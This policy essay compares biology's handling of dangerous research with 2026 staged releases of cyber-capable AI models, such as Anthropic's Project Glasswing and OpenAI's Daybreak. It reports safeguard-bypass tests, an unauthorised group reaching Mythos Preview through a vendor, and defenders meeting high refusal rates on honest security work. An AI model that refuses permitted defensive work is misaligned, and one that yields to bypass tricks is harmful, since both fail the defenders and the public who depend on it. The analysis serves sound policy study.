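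The comparison is limited because the Asilomar scientists were worried about accidents, and their precautions kept bacteria inside a laboratory. A developer that releases a model is choosing to give strangers access to it, and some of them will be criminals. Keeping the model on the company's own servers can provide some of the containment that a laboratory does, but the hospital computers that need patches are outside the company.

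The biologists were also setting rules for themselves, but they had a personal reason to be careful because they and their staff would have been the first to catch an infection. A software executive has much less to fear from an attack on a distant hospital, so outside checks are more important for AI than they were at Asilomar.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, introduced guidelines on recombinant DNA nearly 50 years ago and still requires institutions to follow them as a condition of its grants. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards while removing paperwork for low-risk research. Under the draft, each institution would have to promise in writing to comply and get NIH's approval every four years.

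The biologists' pause lasted only about seven months for most of the work, though researchers then had to pay for containment and wait longer to run the most dangerous experiments. These burdens were bearable partly because the biologists could build much of the needed protection themselves. An AI developer can build safeguards, but it depends on other companies to patch their own software.

### The H5N1 papers

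In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each reported mutations that let H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, spread through the air between ferrets. Flu often spreads among ferrets much as it does among people. After both researchers sent papers to leading journals, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods.

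The government passed this request on to the journals in December and said it was working on a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them (CIDRAP News, *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011). The virologist Vincent Racaniello objected that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view (Zimmer, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, 2011). A list of approved readers would probably leave such people out. Saxe makes a similar complaint about restricted AI models.

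In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers and supplied new information. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority now thought the mutant viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the details to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that secrecy would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was common. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would still directly help someone make a dangerous virus, and that the health benefits would be slow to arrive.

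All the board's members agreed that there was no workable way to share sensitive results only with people who had a legitimate need for them. Redaction would therefore have kept the details from health officials who could use them, so the board had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one. The board still said that a recipe for a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne should stay out of Fouchier's paper.

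The Dutch government separately required an export licence for Fouchier's paper. He said he was prepared to publish without one, Scudellari reports in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* The paper appeared in June 2012, and a Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, although Fouchier's employer appealed, as Grant describes in *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*.

Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the letter that ended the pause, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues said the pause's aims had been "met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. The United States was still finishing its rules on funding such work. The researchers who wanted to resume the experiments were also the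 ones who decided when conditions were good enough to do so.

The board thought all this had started too late. It wanted institutions to identify dangerous work early, while they could still change the experiment, rather than when a paper was ready to print. An AI developer that first considers defenders a week before launch makes the same mistake.

### From review to a funding ban

The US government then shifted its attention from individual papers to research funding. In October 2014 it paused new funding for a type of gain-of-function research: some experiments that might make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 after adopting a review procedure. A broader policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function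 Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

They missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review borderline proposals and should normally finish within 90 days. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

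Proposals must go to review if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", even if they aren't confident it will happen. OpenAI expressed a similar degree of doubt in August when it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. But the policy is stricter than Asilomar about what happens next. Researchers can change a borderline experiment to make it safe, but if the work remains dangerous, better containment won't make it eligible for funding.

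Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the new US policy on gain-of-function research and says it would rule out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for identifying dangerous research. Without such criteria, two reviewers could easily disagree about the same proposal.

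### GPT-2, an early experiment in AI

OpenAI tried to apply some of these ideas in 2019 to GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs but is primitive by today's standards. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and online abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, which gave it nine months to study the effects.

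OpenAI used the time to work with four research organisations and to build tools for recognising the model's writing. One tool identified text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy, though text generated in some ways was harder to detect. OpenAI also monitored public forums where malicious users might gather. It found some discussion of misuse, but no sign that the people involved had the skills or plans to carry it out. It attributed the discussion to media coverage of its own announcement, so its warning may have increased interest in misusing the model.

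Solaiman and colleagues took the lack of visible misuse as one reason to release the largest version, though they acknowledged that skilled criminals and governments would be hard to observe. We can't tell from the result whether staging the release prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous. But OpenAI concluded that less skilled users were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

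The delay was controversial. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that others could build one. A student in Munich planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called GROVER, argued that releasing such models helps defenders because a generator can be good at recognising its own output. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that detectors can fail.

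OpenAI struggled to find out how close other groups were to copying GPT-2, because researchers usually kept unfinished work private. Szilard had the same problem with Joliot. *Release Strategies* recommends better communication between laboratories. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Such a board could include critics whom a company might prefer to leave out, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something embarrassing.

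A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer that plans to give defenders three months with a model therefore has to protect the weights for that whole time.

### Why AI models are different

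A short delay helps people defending software more than it would have helped people threatened by a bomb or a new virus, so the case for one is stronger in AI than in biology. New vaccines have usually taken years to develop, and even the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year, so holding back the H5N1 papers for another month would have done little to protect anyone. Software makers can sometimes write a patch in days, so delaying a model's release by a month can give them time to fix many of the flaws that attackers would have used.

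Distributing a software patch can be harder than distributing a vaccine. A health ministry can buy vaccine for a whole country and send it to clinics, but unless the software updates itself, millions of owners have to install the patch. A developer that waits only until patches exist may therefore release its model while most of the machines at risk are still unprotected.

A would-be bioterrorist who read the H5N1 papers would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill. A model that enables cyberattacks can supply much of the skill as well as the knowledge. The biologists' willingness to publish in 2012 therefore only weakly supports releasing such a model to everyone.

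In physics and biology, someone other than the researcher could often block publication or funding. Breit needed only the cooperation of a few journal editors to control what American physicists published, and NIH can withhold grants. AI developers release models on their own servers and pay for them with their own revenue and investors' money. Under the 2026 biology policy, institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the policy says that stopping all dangerous research would require new legislation. Until a law lets someone outside the company delay a release, the company's own release board may be the only body that can.

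The H5N1 board could not recall a paper after publication, and it had no way to share the details with only the right people. A developer that hosts its own model can restrict access and withdraw it later, although it can't take back an exploit a user has already saved. The board's reasons for publishing in full therefore don't justify giving the public unrestricted access to a hosted model. They are more relevant to open-weight models, since uploading the weights is like publishing a paper.

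## Giving defenders a head start: what developers have done and what it achieved

AI companies spent much of 2026 trying to share dangerous models only with the people who needed them, an approach the H5N1 board had found unworkable. They could try it because they host the models themselves.

How strictly a developer should limit access depends on how dangerous the model is. If attackers can already get much the same abilities elsewhere, the developer can offer the model to everyone and encourage defenders to adopt it, for instance with discounts. With a more dangerous model, it can check who each user is and allow only the tasks that person's job requires. It can withhold the most dangerous models from all but a few users, but then most defenders go without them too. Anthropic started near the strict end in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos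 Preview, and has since moved towards the middle.

Giving defenders access is only one of several steps towards safer machines, and each step can fail in its own way.

| Step | What the developer decides | How it can fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose defenders | Whose systems matter most | Places go to firms that were already well protected | Whole sectors or regions have no members |
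| Vet them | How much proof to demand | Impostors get in, or small applicants give up | Unknown users, or long queues |
| Give access and credits | Which requests to allow and fund | The model refuses honest work, or nobody has time to use it | Frequent refusals, unspent credits |
| Check findings | Who confirms a flaw | False or exaggerated reports go out | Maintainers reject many reports |
| Report them | How fast, and in what order | Maintainers drown, or known flaws sit in a queue | A growing backlog |
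| Get patches written | Whether to send drafts, money or people | Nobody has time to review a fix | Maintainers reply but don't repair |
| Get patches installed | Whom to warn, and when to publish details | Owners don't update | Attacks on flaws that already have a patch |
| Widen access | Who comes next, with which safeguards | Criminals get in before the repairs are done | Attacks that use the model |

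### Choosing who goes first

Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) explains that the first partners build and maintain software that the internet and other essential services depend on. Fixing this software protects far more people than the partner's own staff. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

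One complaint is that the model went to wealthy technology firms while hospitals, small countries and volunteers waited. Anthropic seems to have partly accepted this when it chose the next group. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had not represented well. But Anthropic still chose partners mainly by how many people an attack on them could affect, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million. An attack on a 200-bed hospital would affect far fewer people, but could be just as deadly for its patients.

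If there are only 50 places, choosing by reach is defensible. Giving one to a browser maker probably protects more patients than giving it to any single hospital. But that doesn't help with the hospital's own weaknesses, such as a badly configured network or a booking program that a former employee wrote.

Hospitals can get some help through an intermediary. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consultancies such as Accenture and security companies such as CrowdStrike that may use OpenAI's cyber models on their customers' behalf. The customers never get access to the models. A hospital that can afford the service doesn't have to hire specialists to run a model.

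OpenAI has promised defenders $1 billion, which its *Daybreak* page describes as credits for using the Daybreak programme. Credits do little for a water company with no security engineer to use them. A grant that paid for one engineer shared by ten small utilities might do more good than ten separate grants of credits.

Anthropic opened its programme much further in October. According to NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, the lowest level of access is now open to operators of critical infrastructure of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. Open-source maintainers and individual researchers who have found flaws before can also apply, and Anthropic aims to reply within days. This addresses much of the complaint about who may apply, although the large firms had already had the model for six months.

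Access also depends on alliances. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes work with NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), by December Anthropic had opened a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to vetted cyber teams in the American public sector. An American company can verify an allied government's identity more easily than that of an agency it has never dealt with. But countries outside these alliances have to rely mostly on fixes to widely shared software. Developers could reduce this unfairness by publishing their criteria for access, reserving some places for poorer countries and letting rejected applicants appeal.

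### Vetting users without shutting out defenders

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, published on 6 October 2026, announced that the company was merging Glasswing with its other programme for vetted security staff and dividing access into three tiers. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* describes what each tier allows. The defence tier covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. The red-team tier adds authorised break-in tests, but individuals can't join and the review may take weeks. The specialised tier is for a few organisations that test infrastructure such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

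Safeguards intervene far more often in some access tiers than in others. ENTER.CO reports an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 attack scenarios. With defence access, the safeguards intervened at some point in 46 of them. With red-team access they never intervened, and the model completed 34. OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers differ about as sharply. A criminal who gets into the lowest tier by deception therefore gains much less than one who steals a red-team login, so the upper tiers should have the strictest checks.

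Careful checks on an organisation don't guarantee that only its own staff use its account. An unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, and critics can fairly cite this as evidence that restricting access doesn't keep everyone else out. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key. It also monitors use and makes users sign legal declarations. Monitoring matters because a physical key stops a thief who has only stolen a password, but not a dishonest employee.

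Restricting access still helps after a leak, because the developer has a better chance of spotting a handful of intruders than of watching every criminal who could use a public model, and it can lock the intruders out. But defenders have lost part of their head start. A developer that discovers a leak should promptly warn its partners and the authorities so that defenders know to hurry.

A developer can also give defenders a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which business customers submit their own code and get back a list of flaws with suggested patches. They cannot ask the model for an exploit. A criminal might still submit someone else's code as his own to find its flaws, but he would have to build the attack without the service.

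Safeguards also hinder honest users. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for vetted specialists, completed only 57.3% of advanced requests in the company's test. Researchers complained, and OpenAI trained the model's successor to refuse far less often.

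Saxe would go further and open the models to as many defenders as possible. He points out that people raised the same fears about strong encryption in the 1990s and later about hacking tools such as Metasploit, and argues that openness proved right each time. Metasploit is a weak precedent for a model that finds new flaws, but his complaint about who gets left out is sound. Anthropic requires individual researchers to have a record of finding flaws before they can join its defence tier. This excludes students who have yet to find one, though Saxe hopes such people will invent new defences. Developers could admit them through a university that vouches for them, or let them use the full model only on practice systems.

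### What Project Glasswing found

Two searches took place under the Glasswing name, and people often confuse them. The partners searched their own software and by 22 May had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The Cloud Security Alliance counts the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported among the partners' 10,000, so the repair rate it calculates from the two numbers means very little.

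By that date, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source candidates that the model rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. The model was therefore more reliable at finding flaws than at judging their severity. Anthropic calculated that, if the unchecked candidates were similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

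News reports give two repair figures for the same day, 75 of 530 and 97 of 1,596. Both are correct, but the first covers only serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 of these to maintainers, who had patched 75. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the second pair from Anthropic's public tally, which covers flaws of every severity. If the second pair includes the first, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws and about 2% of the rest, which is a sensible priority given how overworked they are.

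Anthropic said the numbers were low because most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, some had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The figures also include 1,129 reports that Anthropic sent unchecked because the maintainers had asked for everything at once.

The 90-day period has ended for all the flaws reported in May, so the later figures are a better test. The table compares the May totals with those on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, as updated on 2 November.

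| Open-source flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, and many of the reports were too recent for anyone to have fixed the flaws. But maintainers had patched fewer flaws by November than Anthropic had reported to them by May. That is a poor result for about the first six months of a programme meant to get flaws fixed before similar models spread.

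VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, which makes the result look even worse. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this is lower than the dashboard's 629. The 217 are individual findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 covers every reported flaw for which the maintainer has since released a patch, even if the maintainer never replied. The larger number better measures how many flaws have a patch. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

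### Checking and reporting the findings

Most of the 37,966 candidates were still awaiting human review. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic calls this review the step that limits the programme's pace, and says it hasn't yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed.

The 94.2% includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Maintainers can also judge the findings much more harshly. KIberblick reports that in May Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and was left with one minor flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a later batch of 45 reports, of which Stenberg had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen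 of those weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six, all of low severity.

Curl may be an unusually hard target, because experts have spent years searching it for vulnerabilities. The later reports also came from a service Anthropic launched in October, which scans a project at its maintainer's request and leaves the maintainer to sort the results. This removes Anthropic's queue by shifting the work to volunteers. They agreed to it, but volunteers can't easily know in advance that most of the reports will waste their time.

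On 26 October curl began accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving an "avalanche" of them from all sources. This should worry developers because coordinated disclosure depends on maintainers reading private reports. If maintainers stop, attackers can learn about a flaw as soon as they do.

Smaller programmes have done better. OpenAI describes a review of 27 software projects by ENISA and a sister agency, in which maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. KIberblick runs its own AI search and checks each flaw before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures come from OpenAI and KIberblick, which sell or run the tools involved, and nobody knows whether their methods would work for tens of thousands of findings. Still, a developer that sends fewer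 reports, each with a reproducible demonstration, will probably get more flaws fixed per hour of a maintainer's time.

Delaying reports is also risky. VulnCheck warned in June that attackers might discover some of the unreported flaws before Anthropic reported them. In November it cited more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates as proof that others were finding the flaws first. The duplicates don't prove this, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. A flaw that someone else had already reported would be among the 419 withdrawn entries, some of which are there only because Anthropic edited them. VulnCheck's June warning is still a good reason to report the most dangerous confirmed flaws first.

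### From a report to an installed patch

Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws much faster than the open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning service for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These customers didn't have to persuade an outside maintainer to read a report. The patching bottleneck is therefore worst where a volunteer maintains software that thousands of companies use for free, and extra help should go there first.

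Much of the help is access to more AI. Anthropic's August fund offers $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers, compared with the $4 million in cash the company had given earlier. Some AI tools can help fix flaws as well as find them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes one tool that traces a flaw through the code and drafts a patch, and another that tests whether the patch blocks the exploit. Engineers still have to review each patch before adding it, so skilled people's time is still scarce.

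Faster patching also makes more work for the people who install patches. A recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic rightly presents this as a sign of progress, but organisations were already taking a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. A hospital technician who could barely keep up with last year's updates may now fall behind.

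Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until they are patched, and the company says that a patch upstream doesn't mean that users have installed it. So the Glasswing figures don't show how many machines became safer. CERT Polska, Poland's cyber emergency team, offers a better example to follow. It used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that these stopped attacks it had already seen, though router owners still have to install them.

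Nobody has yet shown that these programmes have reduced break-ins overall. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because owners patched the flaws before attackers could exploit them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare similar flaws that did and didn't go through the programme.

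### Opening a model to the public

In early June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. But by August it had made one broadly available as Claude Fable 5. Classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model does, block cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders. Vetted defenders got the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber abilities available. Releasing two versions lets the public use the model for other work before every flaw is patched, as long as the classifiers work.

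After the launch, Anthropic had to suspend access to both models because the US government issued an export control directive, which governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 even though it had been released separately. Mythos 5 was back in use by 21 August, and by October the public could use an updated version, Fable 5.1. An organisation that builds its defences around one restricted model should plan for losing it without notice.

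OpenAI has generally given more people access. In April, when only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, OpenAI was offering vetted defenders specialised models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, along with $10 million in grants, Dataconomy (2026) reports. It expanded Daybreak in August, adding the current Blue and Red tiers, and by November "thousands" of security professionals were taking part, according to The Vanguard USA.

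Unusually, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public before most vetted defenders could use its full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got the full abilities, and most vetted defenders had to wait for access through Daybreak Blue. Many defenders therefore had no period of early access, and their head start depended on the public version's refusals holding until they could get the stronger version.

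OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used known tricks for getting round safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters around the model may stop some of the requests it doesn't refuse. But an attacker can try many tricks and needs only one to work, so these safeguards can't replace early warning and repairs.

In August, OpenAI delayed Astra because of its cyber abilities and, three days later, released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less. The two decisions are compatible because GPT-5.6-Cyber was less capable and went only to vetted users, though The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes an apparent contradiction. The article's more lasting criticism is that OpenAI's safety framework grades how capable a model is but doesn't determine who may use it. If vetting is what keeps a dangerous model away from criminals,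 outsiders need to know the vetting rules as well as the model's grade.

### Whether outsiders can check the results

Bruce Schneier was an early critic of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws it found. He thought the data looked odd and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

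Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it has given outsiders a partial way to check its claims later. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Changing even one word of the description would produce a different hash, so when Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered its account. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw was serious, or that an older model would have missed it.

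The ledger covers only the open-source scan. Some of Glasswing's partners reported far more flaws, at least 129,000 confirmed between April and July, but outsiders can't check that figure as they can the ledger. Pplware's *Anthropic liberta o Claude Mythos após descobrir mais de 129 mil falhas* adds that the total for all partners may be at least five times higher by Anthropic's estimate, and that more than 33,000 of the partner and open-source findings were rated high or critical. unwire.hk says that Anthropic published no severity breakdown or repair rate for the 129,000. Without a repair rate, we don't know whether the partners have fixed most of these flaws or whether a large number could still be used to break into important systems.

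Restricting access can also be good marketing, because a model that only 50 organisations may use sounds powerful and makes those organisations look important. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. VulnCheck has a commercial interest too, since it sells data on vulnerabilities and ended its criticism of Glasswing with an advertisement for its own products. The patches are still real, but a company selling a search tool has much more reason to advertise how many flaws it finds than to mention how many remain open.

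An independent auditor could settle much of this without helping attackers. It could take a random sample of a few hundred partner findings under a confidentiality agreement, check whether each was real and serious, find out when the patch reached users, and publish only the totals. Partners might not like it, but a developer that wants credit for giving defenders a head start could make the audit a condition of joining.

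## Deciding how long the head start should last

A release board has to choose the length of the head start, or at least a rule for ending it, before the head start begins, even though an auditor can't find out how many flaws defenders fixed until afterwards. Each extra week gives defenders time to fix more flaws but also keeps the model from people who would use it well, and eventually the harm of waiting another week outweighs the benefit.

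### What another month is worth

A test that American courts use for carelessness helps to find that point. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a case about the Anna C, a barge carrying flour that was tied to a New York pier. In January 1944, workers retied the barge's lines to let a tug past while the bargee, the man employed to look after it, was away. The barge broke loose, crashed and sank. Casebriefs gives Judge Hand's rule as B < PL, meaning that an owner must take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Keeping a bargee aboard was such a precaution, so the owner was partly at fault.

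Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more exact to compare the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting costs $8 million a day, including lost sales and what the public loses by not having the model. A 30-day wait prevents $400 million of harm, a 60-day wait $700 million and a 120-day wait $850 million. Longer waits add less benefit per day because defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first.

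| Length of wait | Cost of waiting | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $240m | $400m | $160m |
| 60 days | $480m | $700m | $220m |
| 120 days | $960m | $850m | −$110m |

Of these three options, 60 days is best. Extending the head start from 30 to 60 days costs $240 million and prevents $300 million of harm, while extending it from 60 to 120 days costs another $480 million and prevents only $150 million more.

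The board should test each added period separately, because a wait can pass the formula as a whole and still be too long. If the harm prevented rises evenly between day 60 and day 120, a 90-day wait costs $720 million and prevents $775 million of harm, so it passes. But the last 30 days of that wait cost $240 million and prevent only $75 million of harm.

The right length for the head start can depend on what rivals release. If another company gives everyone an equally capable model on day 30, the developer should end the head start then, because waiting longer prevents nothing. Waiting until day 60 anyway would turn a gain of $160 million into a loss of $80 million.

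The developer usually doesn't know what its rivals will do, which is a good reason to set review dates. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival releases its model on day 30, and otherwise none does before day 60. On average, a developer gains $70 million if it commits to 60 days and $160 million if it commits to 30. If it plans for 60 days but reviews the plan on day 30, it gains an average of $190 million, because it stops early only if the rival has released.

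The result also depends on the cost of waiting. If each day of delay costs $10 million, 30 and 60 days are equally good, and if it costs more, 30 days is better. A developer knows its lost sales quite precisely, whereas estimates of harm to strangers are easy to dispute, so a board under commercial pressure will tend to choose too short a wait.

A developer can make a long wait much cheaper by releasing the model with its cyber abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If that cut the cost to $2 million a day and the blocks held, 120 days would become the best of the three waits. The board then has to decide how long to restrict those abilities.

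### A game between a developer, a defender and an attacker

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026, Landolt and colleagues try to calculate the best head start, meaning how long to keep an AI model from attackers. Arora's earlier disclosure model was about how long to keep one flaw secret.

In the game, an AI developer first commits to a number of weeks during which only a defender will have its new model. The defender and an attacker then compete over one, two or three software flaws for up to 48 weeks, and each can take one action a week on one flaw. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the final week to find each side's best strategy. They repeat this for every possible head start to find which one suits the developer best.

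The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then install it at an even pace over nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can skip the search and build an exploit by comparing the old code with the new. An attacker with a working exploit can attack every week, but does less damage as more users install the patch.

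Each attempt at a step succeeds with a certain probability, which is higher for a player with a better AI model. The developer can choose among three policies:

- **Public release** gives the new model to both sides at once.
- **Pre-release** gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after a chosen number of weeks.
- **Embargo** leaves both sides with the previous model throughout.

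The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus 0.05 for each week it withholds the model from the attacker. Welfare is a negative number that combines the expected damage with a small penalty for each action the defender takes. One unit is the damage from a week of attacks through a flaw that nobody has patched.

A head start helps because, with Mythos Preview, the defender takes longer on average to ship a patch than the attacker takes to build an exploit. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The attacker has a 0.31 chance of finding a flaw each week and then a 0.26 chance each week of turning it into an exploit, which takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender finds the flaw at the same rate, then has a weekly chance of 0.31 of writing a patch and 0.37 of testing it, and needs one more week to ship it, for a total of about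 10.2 weeks. The table gives the same calculation for all five models in the study, assuming a single flaw and an attacker who doesn't copy from the patch.

| Model both sides use | Weeks until the exploit works | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

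Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker goes from nearly five weeks behind to three weeks ahead. Users still need nine weeks to install the patch. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still uses Opus 4.6, the patch ships after 10.2 weeks and the exploit works after 11.7, so the defender is ahead again.

Results from the full game were similar. When both sides had the same model, attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, and the defender's welfare hardly changed (from −13.79 to −13.22). When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's welfare rose to −9.47.

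Landolt and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the exact rates by varying them at random, 150 times for each of the four steps from one model to the next. Early access for the defender was the best policy in 80 to 95% of these draws. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. Two flaws probably need longer because the defender can work on only one of them each week.

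In tests of which abilities matter most, faster patch testing and patch writing reduced successful attacks more than any change on the attacker's side. A developer that helps maintainers test patches may therefore need a shorter head start than one that only sends them more reports.

### How far to trust the 168 days

The weekly success rates are GPT-5.1's estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had the model play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from benchmark results. Five characters played by one model probably share many of its mistakes. The random draws vary the rates only as much as these characters disagreed, so the range of 80 to 95% looks more reassuring than it should.

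There is even less evidence for the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which a limited head start beats the alternatives. If the cost is high enough, the best head start is zero. Their value of 0.05 makes a week's delay one-twentieth as bad as a week of attacks through a completely unpatched flaw. If a week of waiting costs $56 million, as in the earlier invented example, that flaw would have to cause $1.12 billion of damage a week. One flaw in the game could stand for hundreds of real ones, but then it is hard to say what "two flaws" means, which matters because the best head start doubles between one flaw and two.

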